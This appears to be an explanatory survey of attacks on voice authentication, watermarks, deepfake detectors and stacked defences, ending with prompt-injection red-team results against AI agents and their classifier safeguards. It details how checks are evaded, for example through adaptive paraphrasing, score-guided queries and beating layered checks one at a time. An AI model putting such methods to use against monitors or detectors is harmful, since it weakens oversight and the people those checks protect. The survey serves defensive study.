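The login may also control what the caller says. Kassis and Hengartner (2021), in *Practical Attacks on Voice Spoofing Countermeasures*, distinguish three schemes. A text-dependent check uses the same phrase every time, so a fraudster might get through by replaying an old recording. A text-independent check accepts any words. A text-prompted check asks for a new random phrase on each attempt, and a speech-to-text program confirms that the caller said it. If a text-prompted login also has a countermeasure, a clip has to pass the verifier, the countermeasure and the speech-to-text program at once.

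### How often voice checks make mistakes

The false acceptance rate is the share of impostors that a check lets in, and the false rejection rate is the share of genuine users that it turns away. A stricter threshold lowers the first and raises the second. The equal error rate is the value of both rates at the threshold where they are equal, so a lower one means a better check.

In *Dictionary Attacks on Speaker Verification*, Marras, Korus and colleagues (2022) built four verifiers and tested them on clips of about two and a half seconds. At a threshold that accepted 1% of impostors, the verifiers rejected genuine speakers 19% to 29% of the time. Commercial systems may do much better, but such errors are why voice logins often allow several attempts. A customer with a 20% chance of rejection on each attempt has only a 0.8% chance of failing three independent attempts in a row, but a fraudster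 also gets three attempts.

A voice verifier's false acceptance rate usually measures how often it accepts other people speaking in their own voices, so it isn't the attacker's success rate per attempt, p. Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) set a verifier's false acceptance rate at 0.01% in *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*. They then cloned the voices of 50 Mandarin speakers with three freely available programs, using 20 minutes of speech from each person. The verifier accepted 43.1% of the clips from one program, 56.2% from another and 82.7% from the third. Even at the lowest of these rates, at least one of three independent attempts would succeed 82% of the time.

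When a verifier is this weak against clones, the countermeasure has to catch most of them. The countermeasure that Hong and colleagues trained had an equal error rate of 0.83% on new clips from the same three programs that had produced its training data, but 24.84% on clips from eight other speech generators. At the threshold that gives the higher rate, it accepts about a quarter of the fakes and rejects about a quarter of the genuine speakers. The second test had only 326 clips, so the exact figure is uncertain, but the gap is far too large to be sampling error. An attacker may therefore gain more by switching to a generator that wasn't used to train the countermeasure than by trying again with the same one. Hong and colleagues didn't test repeated attempts, and they trained the verifier themselves, so their results don't describe any particular bank's system.

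### Six attempts at a text-prompted login

Kassis and Hengartner, in *Breaking Security-Critical Voice Authentication* (2023), tested a complete text-prompted login. They chose 474 convincing cloned clips of 48 people. Their method processes each clip to remove general traces of machine generation that many countermeasures rely on, while keeping the voice and words recognisable. It doesn't need feedback from the target system, so each attempt doesn't build on earlier ones.

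The 14 countermeasures in the test, all from published research, accepted 1.9% to 4.0% of the unprocessed clips and 11.6% to 65.8% of the processed ones.

The researchers combined each countermeasure with each of five verifiers, including Amazon Connect Voice ID, a commercial product for call centres. The table shows success rates for some combinations. The single-attempt rates, p, are calculated from the rates for N attempts, which equal 1 − (1 − p)^N.

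| Countermeasure | Verifier | One attempt | Three attempts | Six attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCG | Research model (x-vector) | 57% | 91.8% | 99.3% |
| SSNet | Amazon Voice ID | 40% | 78.8% | 95.5% |
| AASIST-L | Amazon Voice ID | 9.8% | 26.7% | 46.2% |
| WAV2VEC | Amazon Voice ID | 3.0% | 8.6% | 16.5% |
| LCNN | Amazon Voice ID | 1.7% | 4.9% | 9.6% |

The first row is the source of the widely quoted claim that the attack succeeds up to 99% of the time within six attempts. The University of Waterloo's press release *How secure are voice authentication systems really?* also reports a 10% success rate against Amazon's system in one four-second attack, rising to over 40% in less than 30 seconds. Those figures are closest to the AASIST-L row. Amazon's product had no countermeasure at the time, so the table shows results for Amazon's verifier with various research detectors added. The six-attempt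 success rate ranges from under 10% to over 95% depending on the detector, and it is weak evidence of how secure Amazon's product was as customers used it.

Amazon added a countermeasure after the researchers reported their findings, but the researchers left testing it to later work. The product has since reached its end of life. Support was due to end on 20 May 2026, according to a notice in AWS's *Use real-time caller authentication with Voice ID in Connect Customer*.

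### What the six-attempt figures assume

Six independent attempts with a 10% chance each would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.9^6, or 47%. This is consistent with the press release's "over 40%" but doesn't independently confirm it, because Kassis and Hengartner calculated their six-attempt figures with the same formula, without making six attempts on one account. They measured the share of clips that passed both the verifier and the countermeasure, multiplied it by 0.86 (the average success rate against two speech-to-text programs in a test of 25 clips), and calculated the chance of at least one success in three or six attempts.

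The calculation assumes that attempts are independent and that every customer is equally easy to imitate. Kassis and Hengartner argue that attempts can be treated as independent because an attacker can choose from many speech generators and many recordings of the victim. But some voices may be easier to clone than others, and repeated attempts succeed less often when targets vary in difficulty, as in jailbreak benchmarks. If clones never passed for half the customers and passed 20% of the time for the other half, six attempts would succeed against 37% of customers instead of 47%. An attacker who keeps changing generators would probably come closer to 47% than one who reuses a single clone.

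The results also show that a login's two checks can depend on each other. Amazon's verifier accepted 65.3% of the processed clips and the LCNN countermeasure accepted 17.9%. If the checks were independent, about 12% of clips would pass both, but the published success rates imply that only about 2% did. The clips that fooled this countermeasure had apparently lost some resemblance to the victim.

The 2021 version of the research instead tuned clips on substitute models and relied on them to work against the real target. It reported success rates of up to 93.57%. By 2023, the researchers had concluded that relying on such transfer between countermeasures was impractical.

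### One voice that matches many people

A fraudster who doesn't have a recording of the victim can try a voice that resembles many people at once. This is called a dictionary attack, after password attacks that try a list of common words. It exploits wide differences between people in how easily a verifier confuses them with others.

Marras and colleagues started with ordinary recordings and adjusted each one, step by step, to raise its average similarity to the voiceprints of 1,000 people. They then tested the results, which they called master voices, on 1,000 other people. At a threshold with a 1% false acceptance rate, the average master voice matched 69% of women and 38% of men. Before adjustment, the recordings had matched 2.4% of women and 0.4% of men. The researchers don't know why women were more vulnerable.

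Reaching these rates requires full access to the verifier, and the adjustments were specific to it. On other verifiers, master voices made this way matched 3% to 9% of women, little better than ordinary recordings. Another version of the attack used only similarity scores from the verifier and adjusted the settings of a voice-cloning program instead of the sound itself. The resulting voices matched 27% of women and 9% of men on the verifier used in the search. They also matched 11% to 17% of women on the three other verifiers, so they seem to have features that make voices easy to confuse on more than one verifier.

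The researchers then allowed five attempts per person and compared ways of choosing the five voices. One was to take the five voices that each matched the most people. Another was to take the best voice first, then the voice that matched the most people the first had missed, and so on. This complementary choice generally gave the highest success rates, except on one verifier with a different design. Among men, the chosen master voices often matched twice as many people as the best selection of ordinary recordings.

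An example shows why variety helps. Suppose a bank has 100 customers and voice A matches 30 of them. Voice B matches 28, but 26 of those also match A, so A and B together reach only 32 customers. Voice C matches just 15, but only three of those also match A, so A and C together reach 42. C is therefore a better second attempt than B, even though it matches fewer customers on its own.

The same overlap limits what five attempts can achieve. If five voices each matched 27% of women independently, together they would match about 79%. In practice, someone who matches one voice is more likely to match the others, so the total should be lower.

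A dictionary attack suits a thief who has found a phone and knows nothing about its owner, or someone who doesn't care which account they get into.

### Searching with scores and without them

Like attacks on images, audio attacks began with full access to the model. In *Audio Adversarial Examples* (2018), Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner made barely audible changes to recordings that caused DeepSpeech, a speech recognition program, to transcribe them as any sentence the researchers chose. The altered recordings worked as audio files sent directly to the program, but not when played aloud.

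In *Who is Real Bob?*, Guangke Chen and colleagues described FakeBob, a similar attack on speaker recognition that works without access to the model's internals. It uses similarity scores to guide its search, much as Ilyas and colleagues did earlier with image classifiers. It needs thousands of scores but no recording of the victim.

Hwang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scores Know Bob's Voice*, greatly reduced that number by searching only the voices that a specially trained speech generator could produce, instead of all possible sounds. The table gives the average number of queries per successful attack on five research verifiers, at the equal-error-rate threshold and at a stricter one.

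| Search | Queries, looser threshold | Queries, stricter threshold | Success rate, stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| All possible sounds, as in FakeBob | 6,300 | 13,600 | 100% |
| Ordinary speech generator | 4,400 | 11,000 | 72.6% |
| Specially trained generator | 300 | 800 | 100% |

A second attack by the same researchers used exactly 50 scores. A voiceprint in these systems is a list of numbers, t_1 to t_d, and so is the verifier's summary of a new clip, f_1 to f_d. With both lists scaled to the same length, the similarity score is

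s = f_1·t_1 + f_2·t_2 + … + f_d·t_d.

An attacker who can estimate a clip's numbers with a different verifier can turn each score into an approximate equation about the unknown voiceprint. Fifty equations don't determine the voiceprint exactly, because it contains many more numbers than that, but they can narrow it down enough for the generator to produce a similar voice. A single clip made this way succeeded 62% to 92% of the time at the looser threshold and 17% to 60% at the stricter one.

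Hwang and colleagues argue that real services may leak scores even if the customer sees only "accepted" or "rejected", because the full result often travels to the customer's app. They couldn't confirm this on commercial systems because the owners refused permission for tests. Their attack targets only the verifier, not any check that the speaker is a live person.

If the service reveals only acceptance or rejection, its answers give a guided search almost no information. The attack ends at the first acceptance, so an attacker who reaches the sixth attempt has always received five rejections. The attacker could have chosen all six clips just as well before the first call, and the best plan is a varied set, like master voices chosen to complement each other. Label-only attacks on images avoid this problem by starting from a success and refining it, but a fraudster who already has a clip that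 the bank accepts doesn't need to improve it.

Commercial voice assistants have resisted some of these methods. In *A Practical Survey on Emerging Threats from AI-driven Voice Attacks*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2023) tried six kinds of attack on systems including Siri, Google Assistant and Samsung's Bixby, and found these systems more robust than earlier research suggested. Attacks that researchers had designed with full access to one model failed on systems they couldn't inspect, and queries to Siri and Bixby gave poor estimates of which changes would help an attack. The speaker checks in such assistants are generally text-dependent, using a fixed phrase such as "Hey Siri", so the results may not apply to a bank that asks for a new phrase each time.

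### How voice attacks differ from attacks on images and text

An attacker can usually upload an altered picture exactly as intended, but sound often has to pass through a loudspeaker, a microphone or a phone line. When Marras and colleagues simulated playback in a room, the share of women matched by one set of master voices fell from 90% to 9%. The share rose to 39% when they also used the simulation to make the voices, so distortion hinders attackers most when they haven't prepared for it.

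Phone lines can also make synthetic speech harder to detect. Kassis and Hengartner sent their clips through a real phone connection, which removes the higher frequencies. Five of the eight countermeasures accepted more processed clips than they had in the app test. WAV2VEC, which was designed to handle phone audio, accepted fewer (6.0%, down from 11.6%). The other seven all accepted more unprocessed clones, 8% to 14% instead of 2% to 3%. The researchers had reset the detectors' thresholds for phone audio, which explains some of the change, but the line also removes details that a detector could use.

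Background noise has a similar effect. It raised the equal error rate of Hong and colleagues' detector from 0.83% to 16.24%, though training on noisy speech lowered the rate on noisy clips to 2.55%.

Time also matters more for voice attacks, because a user has only seconds to answer a text-prompted login. An attacker can't spend hours perfecting a recording of a phrase the bank has only just chosen. Kassis and Hengartner's processing takes about four seconds per clip, which is fast enough. Even if the bank allowed a search with 6,300 queries, the search would take seven hours at that pace.

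The largest difference from jailbreaking is the number of attempts. Kassis and Hengartner treat three and six as typical limits, whereas the jailbreaking experiments of Hughes and colleagues allowed thousands of attempts, including spoken ones. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, six independent attempts give the attacker about a 6% chance. For an even chance within six, each attempt would need about an 11% chance. The voice attacks with high success rates achieved them mainly because a single attempt already worked often.

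Limiting the attempts on each account does not stop an attacker from moving on to the next one. Even against the strongest combination that Kassis and Hengartner tested, an attacker with cloned voices of 100 customers and three attempts at each account would get into about five accounts on average.

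## Can watermarks and deepfake detectors survive an attacker who keeps regenerating?

Limiting attempts, as a bank can do by locking an account after three failed calls, doesn't stop an attacker who makes many versions of a fake in private and publishes one.

Generating more versions helps an attacker only if they can tell which ones will pass. Suppose a detector catches 99% of fakes, and each version passes or fails independently. An attacker with a private copy of the detector needs to test 100 versions on average to find one that passes. An attacker without a copy could make a thousand versions, but whichever one they published would still have only a 1% chance of passing.

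With watermarks, the attacker can also keep altering an item until the hidden signal is probably gone, without querying the detector.

### The argument that no watermark is safe

A common text watermark uses a secret key and the preceding words to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, then nudges the model towards the green ones. If half the vocabulary is green, an unwatermarked 200-word text contains about 100 green words, with a standard deviation of about seven. A text with 145 is more than six standard deviations above that, so the detector can flag it confidently, even though a reader wouldn't notice the watermark.

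In *Watermarks in the Sand*, Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) argue that no such scheme can be strong. A scheme is strong if an attacker with limited computing power can't remove the mark without badly damaging the item. Their proof has three premises.

- **The attacker can judge quality.** The attacker needs to know whether an altered item is still as good an answer to the original prompt. It doesn't have to mean the same thing. A student who hands in a watermarked essay would be just as happy with a different essay that gets the same grade. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the watermarked model could itself be the judge, because checking work is usually easier than producing it.
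- **The attacker can make small changes that preserve quality.** A program replaces a few words or repaints a small patch of a picture at random. Each change needs only some minimum chance of preserving quality, because the attacker discards the changes that the judge rejects. The program can be much weaker than the watermarked model.
- **The changes eventually erase the starting point.** The accepted changes form a random walk through the set of good answers. A chain of good answers must connect any one of them to any other, and the walk must not get stuck in a regular cycle. After enough steps, known as the mixing time, the walk's position hardly depends on where it began.

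The walk's final position depends on the judge and the program that makes the changes, and neither uses the secret key. The detector therefore flags the result only at its false positive rate, the rate at which it flags text that never came from the watermarked model.

If the false positive rate is f, each change preserves quality with probability at least c, and the mixing time is at most t, the attack succeeds with probability of about (1 − f)/2 and needs a number of changes at most proportional to t/c. With a false positive rate of 10%, the success rate is about 45%. The formula divides by two because this version of the theorem guarantees success only for items of at least median quality. A version with stronger assumptions brings the success rate close to 1 − f.

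The theorem applies to text and images, whether the detector is public or secret. Limiting queries to the detector doesn't stop the attack, which makes none. But the theorem doesn't cover weak watermarks, which only have to survive specified changes, such as a limited number of edits. Zhang and colleagues think these are still useful for tracing exact copies and making cheating less convenient. The theorem also doesn't cover detectors that rely on natural traces of machine generation instead of a planted signal.

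Some prompts have only one good answer, which breaks the second premise, but such an answer can't carry a watermark either. The theorem is less of a threat when the attacker needs one particular item, such as a fake clip of a named politician saying certain words. The judge could reject any change of meaning, but the walk would then have fewer routes.

### How well the random walk works

Zhang and colleagues tried the attack on three text watermarks, using passages of about 200 tokens (words or parts of words) from Llama 2 7B. The attack reduced the average detection scores from 3.5 to 8.2 standard deviations above the level for ordinary text to only 0.7 to 1.6 above it. GPT-4 rated the original texts only slightly better than the attacked versions. The attack also worked on two image watermarks after 100 accepted changes per picture.

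After the attack, the green-word watermark's average score was 1.63, just under the 1.645 threshold at which a detector would wrongly flag 5% of ordinary texts. A detector using that threshold would probably still have caught many of the altered passages. However, a university checking thousands of essays couldn't accept so many false accusations, and a stricter threshold would miss more altered texts.

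Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025), in *Sandcastles in the Storm*, tested whether the premises hold in practice. To see whether the walk removes all trace of its starting point, they showed a language model an altered text and two possible originals. In 4,555 tests, with up to 1,000 changes per text, the models they used always identified the right original in the end. This slow mixing removes the theorem's guarantee but doesn't prevent the attack, because a text can lose its watermark while keeping its subject.

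The quality judges were unreliable too. The best, a specially trained GPT-4o, reached an F1 score (a measure that combines false alarms and misses) of 77% against human judgements. The researchers also doubt that a chain of good answers always exists. Turning *Star Wars* into *The Lord of the Rings* through small edits would produce muddled intermediate stories that a strict judge would reject.

They then attacked three watermarks with seven methods of changing the text. The table shows the method that worked best against each watermark, after people had checked the quality of the results. "Lowest point" is the share of texts that would have escaped detection if the attacker had watched the detector's score and stopped when it was lowest.

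| Watermark | Type of change | Escaped at lowest point | Escaped at end | Escaped at end with quality intact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | Whole document | 48.8% | 45.2% | 18.1% |
| KGW (green words) | Short spans | 38.5% | 32.4% | 22.7% |
| SIR | One sentence at a time | 87.7% | 74.7% | 48.6% |
| Average of all 21 combinations | – | 36.4% | 26.1% | 10.5% |

The averages understate how well the attack would work in practice, because they include methods that hardly ever work and an attacker would choose a better one. But even the best methods usually failed after human review. The reviewed figures are rough, since people checked at most 20 successful texts for each combination.

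Watching the detector raised the average success rate from 26.1% to 36.4% before any quality check, and would also let an attacker rerun the walk on texts that had failed. Zhang and colleagues expect their premises to become easier to satisfy as models improve, and Harel-Canada and colleagues accept that better judges could make the attack practical. The 10.5% therefore reflects the tools they had in 2025 and may not hold with better ones.

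### Can a detector win by reading more text?

Attackers can also rewrite the whole text. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) had a language model paraphrase watermarked passages, then paraphrase the results, for up to five rounds. A detector set to flag 1% of human texts caught 99.8% of the watermarked passages before the attack, 80.7% after one round with a program built for paraphrasing, and fewer than 20% after five rounds. Human raters thought 70% of the paraphrases preserved the content well.

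Detector access made the attack stronger. On a smaller model, choosing whichever round had the lowest detection score reduced the share caught from 99.8% to 4.0%. An OpenAI detector that looks for natural traces of machine writing was also tested. One paraphrase reduced its detection rate from 100% to about 92%, and picking the best of ten reduced it to 80%. (The paper's introduction reports a larger fall, to 60%.) If each of the ten paraphrases had an independent 8% chance of escaping, 57% of passages would have escaped instead of 20%, so some passages were evidently much harder to disguise than others.

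Sadasivan and colleagues also proved a limit on any detector:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

AUROC is the chance that the detector rates a random machine-written text as more machine-like than a random human-written one. A value of 1/2 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The total variation distance (TV) measures how much the two kinds of text differ. It is the largest gap, over all sets of texts, between the chance that a machine produces a text in the set and the chance that a person does. TV ranges from 0, when the two sources are identical, to 1, when they never produce the same text.

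Total variation distance (TV) is the largest difference, over all sets of texts, between the probability that a machine text is in the set and the probability that a human text is. The texts that a detector flags are one such set, so the gap between its detection rate and its false positive rate can't exceed TV. If TV is 0.1 and the detector flags 1% of human texts, it can catch at most 11% of machine texts, and its AUROC is at most 0.595. Sadasivan and colleagues expect better language models to lower TV, and paraphrasing can lower it too. A strong watermark raises TV towards 1, so this limit rules out a good watermark detector only if the attacker can first weaken the mark.

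Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept this formula but apply it to a collection of texts instead of one. For n independent texts from the same source, the distance becomes approximately

TV(n) ≈ 1 − e^(−nI),

where I measures how much one text reveals about its source. However small I is, the distance approaches 1 as the texts accumulate, provided that human and machine writing aren't identical. The number of texts required is of the order of

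n ~ (1/TV²) · ln(1/(1 − A)),

where TV is the distance for a single text and A is the desired AUROC. Halving TV quadruples the number of texts. With a TV of 0.1 and a target AUROC of 0.9, the formula gives 230, apart from an unspecified constant. Repetition helps the defender here, much as it helps an attacker who retries.

In one experiment, judging two passages at once instead of one raised a simple detector's AUROC from 73% to 97%. If the detector's scores followed bell curves, a second independent passage would raise the AUROC from 73% to only about 81%, so pairing the passages may have helped in some way beyond adding evidence. Paraphrasing reduced detection performance by about 15%, but detection still improved with longer texts. Chakraborty and colleagues also show that a detector needs more texts when the texts depend on one another, as posts on the same topic do.

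The two formulas are compatible. The survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) points out that the pessimistic result doesn't account for how many texts the detector can collect or how long they are. A platform that suspects an account of being a bot can examine hundreds of posts, whereas a teacher may have only one essay.

A bot can weaken the defender's advantage by posting only texts that a detector has already passed, which leaves that detector with hundreds of low scores to add up. A different detector, which the attacker hasn't tested against, could still benefit from the large number of posts.

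### Protecting an artist's style

Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth slightly alter pictures before an artist publishes them, so that a generator trained on the pictures fails to learn the artist's style. *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (Hönig, Rando and colleagues, 2024) tested these tools against a forger who trains Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 18 protected pictures by one artist. The forger either used the pictures as they were or first cleaned them with one of four methods. The simplest method only added random noise, and three of the four needed no knowledge of the model's internals.

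The study covered five historical and five contemporary artists, with ten prompts for each. Crowdworkers compared pictures made from protected art with ones made from the same artist's unprotected art. In separate questions, they chose which picture looked better and which captured the style better. If the protection had no remaining effect, they would choose each kind about half the time.

Hönig and colleagues conclude that a forger can easily bypass all three tools, and that the results can be indistinguishable in quality from imitations of unprotected art. Most artists they approached were reluctant to take part, so the judges had no particular expertise. The researchers argue that the judges' opinions still matter because such people are potential customers.

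A forger can also try every method on each prompt and keep the best picture. Suppose each of four methods gave a convincing imitation for 40% of prompts. At least one would succeed on 87% of prompts if their successes were independent, but on only 40% if they all succeeded on the same prompts. The forger can judge the results by eye, without a detector, and the artist never learns how many attempts there were.

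The artist also has to act first. Once someone has downloaded a protected picture, its protection can't change, but the forger can keep trying new methods. Even a standard training script that nobody had designed to defeat Glaze weakened its protection considerably. After Hönig and colleagues shared their findings, Glaze's developers released version 2.1, which protects against the specific attacks in the study but can't help pictures that forgers have already downloaded. *GuardDoor* (2025), which proposes a different kind of protection, cites later work that also found protective alterations to pictures fragile.

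### Does public access to the detector matter?

Most companies keep their watermark detectors private because they assume that public ones would help attackers. Milis, Sander and colleagues (2026), in *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?*, measured how much public detectors help attackers of text watermarks. They tested removal, which hides the use of a model, and forgery, which adds the watermark to a text the model didn't write and so falsely blames the model's developer.

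The table gives success rates for one watermark, of a type companies already use, with a detector set to flag one ordinary text in 1,000.

| Attack | No access | Yes-or-no answer | Score for every word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal by rephrasing | 82.0% | 92.9% | 99.5% |
| Removal by changing 10% of words | 6.7% | 8.4% | 97.8% |
| Forgery by rephrasing | 0.1% | 0.3% | 6.2% |
| Forgery by changing 10% of words | 0.1% | 0.1% | 48.3% |

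When the detector gives only yes-or-no answers, an attacker can try increasingly loose paraphrases and keep the first that passes. This succeeds more often than a single blind paraphrase and usually changes the text less, but the gain is modest because the blind paraphrase already works well. Seeing the detector's scores helps the attacker far more, especially with small edits and forgery. Showing only a total score instead of a score for each word doesn't solve the problem, because the attacker can change one word and see how the total moves.

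The 82% is not directly comparable with the low success rates in *Sandcastles in the Storm* because the tests differed. Harel-Canada and colleagues used a detector that would flag about 2.3% of unwatermarked texts, which made it harder to escape, and they asked people whether the quality had survived. Milis and colleagues required stronger evidence before flagging a text and measured only how similar the texts were before and after the attack. The two studies also used different watermarks.

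When the detector gave only yes-or-no answers, forgery succeeded at close to the false positive rate, but an attacker could still succeed by trying many wordings. If each independent wording had a 0.1% chance of success, 693 wordings would give an even chance that at least one succeeded. A public detector would therefore need to limit queries even if it showed no scores.

Milis and colleagues also propose publishing only half of the watermark. The developer uses two secret keys and releases a detector for one of them. An attacker who follows the public detector changes that half of the signal more than the other, and the developer can look for the imbalance.

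The imbalance check caught most of the strongest forgeries by attackers who didn't know about it. Attackers who did know, and who could see word scores for the public half, did better by limiting their changes. With their most successful setting, 69.8% of forgeries fooled the test that uses both keys. The imbalance check then caught about a third of those, so 44.7% of all attempts succeeded. Milis and colleagues call the remaining risk "real but bounded". Their results make a much stronger case for a public detector that gives only a yes-or-no answer than for one that reveals scores.

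For images, studies disagree about which kind of attacker is realistic. *TIGA* (2026) compares attacks on detectors of AI-generated images and allows 1,000 queries for each query-based method, including the Square Attack from earlier work on image classifiers. *ARMOR++* (2026), a study of deepfake detectors, objects that such attacks need hundreds to thousands of queries, and focuses on attacks that never query the target. The objection makes sense for a detector kept inside a forensic laboratory, but not for one that anyone can download.

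What a good test result shows also depends on how much access the attackers had. *Ghosts Beneath Textures* (2026) tests a new detector of AI-generated images against attackers who regenerate the picture or practise on substitute detectors. It claims robustness only against these attacks and ordinary image damage, so its results don't show what would happen if attackers could query the detector itself. *Do Modern Post-Hoc Watermarking Methods Beat Broken-Arrows?* (2026) tests image watermarks against a wider range of attackers. One has full access to the detector, one sees yes-or-no answers, one relies on a substitute for the detector's output, and one gets no feedback.

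*When There Is No Decoder* (2025) describes removing image watermarks as substantially more difficult if the attacker gets no feedback from the watermark detector. However, *Watermarks Attack Watermarks* (2026) reports that a small classifier can identify an image's watermarking scheme from the image alone, so the attacker can choose a suitable removal method without querying the detector.

Repeated queries to the generator can also reveal the mark. Sadasivan and colleagues queried a watermarked language model a million times to estimate its green lists for 181 common words, and could then write texts that the detector wrongly attributed to the model. *Removing Box-Free Watermarks for Image-to-Image Models via Query-Based Reverse Engineering* (2025) claims "perfect success rates" at using queries to remove the ownership marks that some image-processing models add to their output. A company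 that hides its detector therefore also has to watch for suspicious use of its generator.

Some researchers are trying to design watermarks that stay secure when attackers can query the detector. *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* (2026) combines a fixed secret with a changing one. According to its proof, the detector's answers are statistically indistinguishable from answers that depend only on the changing part, so the attacker can recover the fixed secret only up to a random rotation. That could stop an attacker from learning the secret through the detector, but it wouldn't by itself stop the random walk of Zhang and colleagues, which never queries the detector.

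## Does adding a second defence solve the problem?

A second check can greatly increase the number of attempts a repeated attack needs, though often by less than simple multiplication suggests. Suppose an attack must get past two checks that each let through 1% of attacks. If their mistakes are independent, both let an attack through 1% × 1% = 0.01% of the time. The number of attempts needed for an even chance of success rises from 69 to about 6,900.

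Wrongful refusals of ordinary users' requests grow much more slowly. If each check wrongly refuses 0.1% of harmless requests, the two together refuse at most 0.2%.

Whether or not the mistakes are independent, the exact rule for checks A and B is

P(pass both) = P(pass A) × P(pass B, given a pass at A).

The last factor may be lower or much higher than B's usual 1%. It was lower in one of Kassis and Hengartner's voice tests, where clips that fooled the countermeasure tended to fail Amazon's verifier.

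### When both checks miss the same attacks

Suppose 2% of an attacker's prompts are in a language that neither check handles well. Each check lets through a random half of those prompts and blocks everything else. Each check still passes 1% of all the attacker's prompts, but a quarter of the 2%, or 0.5% of the total, gets past both. The attacker needs 139 attempts for an even chance of success, only about twice as many as with one check.

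Even a slight overlap matters. If both checks have the same pass rate p, and ρ is the correlation between their mistakes (0 if unrelated, 1 if identical), then

P(pass both) = p² + ρ · p(1 − p).

| Correlation (ρ), with p = 1% | Attacks that pass both | Attempts for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 6,932 |
| 0.1 | 0.109% | 636 |
| 0.5 | 0.505% | 137 |
| 1 | 1% | 69 |

Work on image classifiers showed early how badly combinations can do against an attacker who knows about them. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), a different team from the one behind PIPETTE, tested three in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, subtitled *Ensembles of Weak Defenses are not Strong*:

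- Feature squeezing compares the classifier's answers for the original picture, a version with fewer colours and a smoothed version. It rejects the picture if the answers differ too much.
- "Specialists+1" combines a general classifier with specialists that each handle only some of the labels. For the ten handwritten digits, that makes up to 21 classifiers.
- The third combination put together three detectors that their designers had never meant to be used together, and rejected a picture if any of them objected.

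The attackers had full access and looked for the smallest change that would fool the combined defences. They succeeded on every picture against feature squeezing and the specialists, and also got past the three detectors. The table gives the average size of the change, measured as total distance, as for HopSkipJump.

| Combination | Pictures | Change needed, no defence | Change needed, combination |
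|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | Digits | 1.38 | 4.76 |
| Feature squeezing | CIFAR-10 | 0.21 | 0.60 |
| Specialists+1 | Digits | 1.38 | 2.50 |
| Three detectors | CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | 0.18 |

The changes in the last column for CIFAR-10 come to between one and three brightness steps out of 255 if spread evenly over a photograph. The 4.76 for digits is about a sixth of the full brightness range per pixel, which a person could see, although He and colleagues call it very small. Reducing the colours alone required a change of 3.86, and adding the smoothed version raised that by only 23%.

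He et al. also checked whether the three detectors shared weaknesses. Pictures designed to fool either of two detectors also fooled the third more than 90% of the time, so the third added little. Pictures designed to fool the third fooled the others only about 20% of the time. This overlap helps explain why the combination was weak. But the experiments measured how much the pictures were changed, not the number of attempts, so they don't show how much a second check slows an attacker who can only send queries.

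*ATHENA* (2020) argues that weak defences can complement one another if there are enough of them and they are diverse. It combines the predictions of many classifiers, each trained on pictures transformed in a different way. In the specialist ensemble, however, up to 21 classifiers all gave the attacker's chosen label, so numbers alone aren't enough.

### When the attacker can tell which check refused

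A four-digit PIN has 10,000 possible values. If the keypad confirmed the first two digits before asking for the other two, a thief would need at most 100 guesses for each pair, or 200 altogether.

Suppose two independent checks each pass 1% of attacks. An attacker who learns only that an attempt failed needs 10,000 attempts on average to get past both. One who can see which check refused can get past the first in about 100 attempts, keep whatever worked, and get past the second in about 100 more, for a total of about 200.

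An attacker who beats the checks one at a time has to change the part of the input that affects the second check without spoiling the part that got past the first. If each change has only a 10% chance of still passing the first check, the second takes about 1,000 attempts on top of the first 100, for a total of 1,100. Teams in the LLMail-Inject contest could see which stage had stopped each email.

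### Two added checks for a browsing agent

Anthropic's auto mode adds two checks to an agent. Prompt injection probes inspect incoming content, such as the text of a web page, and flag hidden instructions before the model acts on them. A classifier inspects the agent's actions and blocks those that look dangerous.

In Anthropic's browser test, professional attackers made ten attempts in each of 129 scenarios. Without added safeguards, 3.70% of attempts against Claude Opus 5 succeeded, and at least one succeeded in 11 of the scenarios. With auto mode, no attempt succeeded. The table compares this result with others from the same system card. The coding and computer-use tests allowed 200 attempts per scenario, and the probes were the only added safeguard. All the results are for models that reason before acting.

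| Test and model | Attempts succeeding, without → with | Scenarios broken, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Browser, Opus 5 | 3.70% → 0% | 11 → 0 of 129 |
| Browser, Opus 4.8 | 31.5% → 0.08% | 81 → 1 of 129 |
| Browser, Mythos 5 | 29.7% → 0% | 71 → 0 of 129 |
| Coding, Opus 5 | 0.56% → 0.18% | 13 → 4 of 40 |
| Coding, Mythos 5 | 0.45% → 0.41% | 8 → 11 of 40 |
| Computer use, Opus 5 | 0.54% → 0.25% | 1 → 1 of 14 |

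The older models give the best evidence that auto mode works. About 406 attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8 alone, and one succeeded against Opus 4.8 with auto mode. If auto mode lets through a similar share of the attacks that succeed against Opus 5 alone, about one attempt in 11,000 would succeed against the two together, and a test with 1,290 attempts would probably find none. Finding no successful attacks in 129 scenarios is therefore good evidence against a common weakness, but a rarer one could still exist in nearly 3% of such scenarios.

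Anthropic writes that the two checks "fail independently" because they act at different points. That is a sensible reason to expect some independence, but the browser figures don't test it because they give only the checks' combined effect.

Another zero is even less informative, because the attacks almost never worked without the defence. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each on Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and no attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Only 0.09% had succeeded without safeguards. In the same test, OpenAI's automatic review reduced the success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%, so nearly a third as many attacks succeeded with it as without it. Anthropic commissioned the test, and OpenAI has since updated its review. An outside researcher later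 reported success rates of roughly 60% to 80% against Claude Code's auto mode in a small sample, according to *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026).

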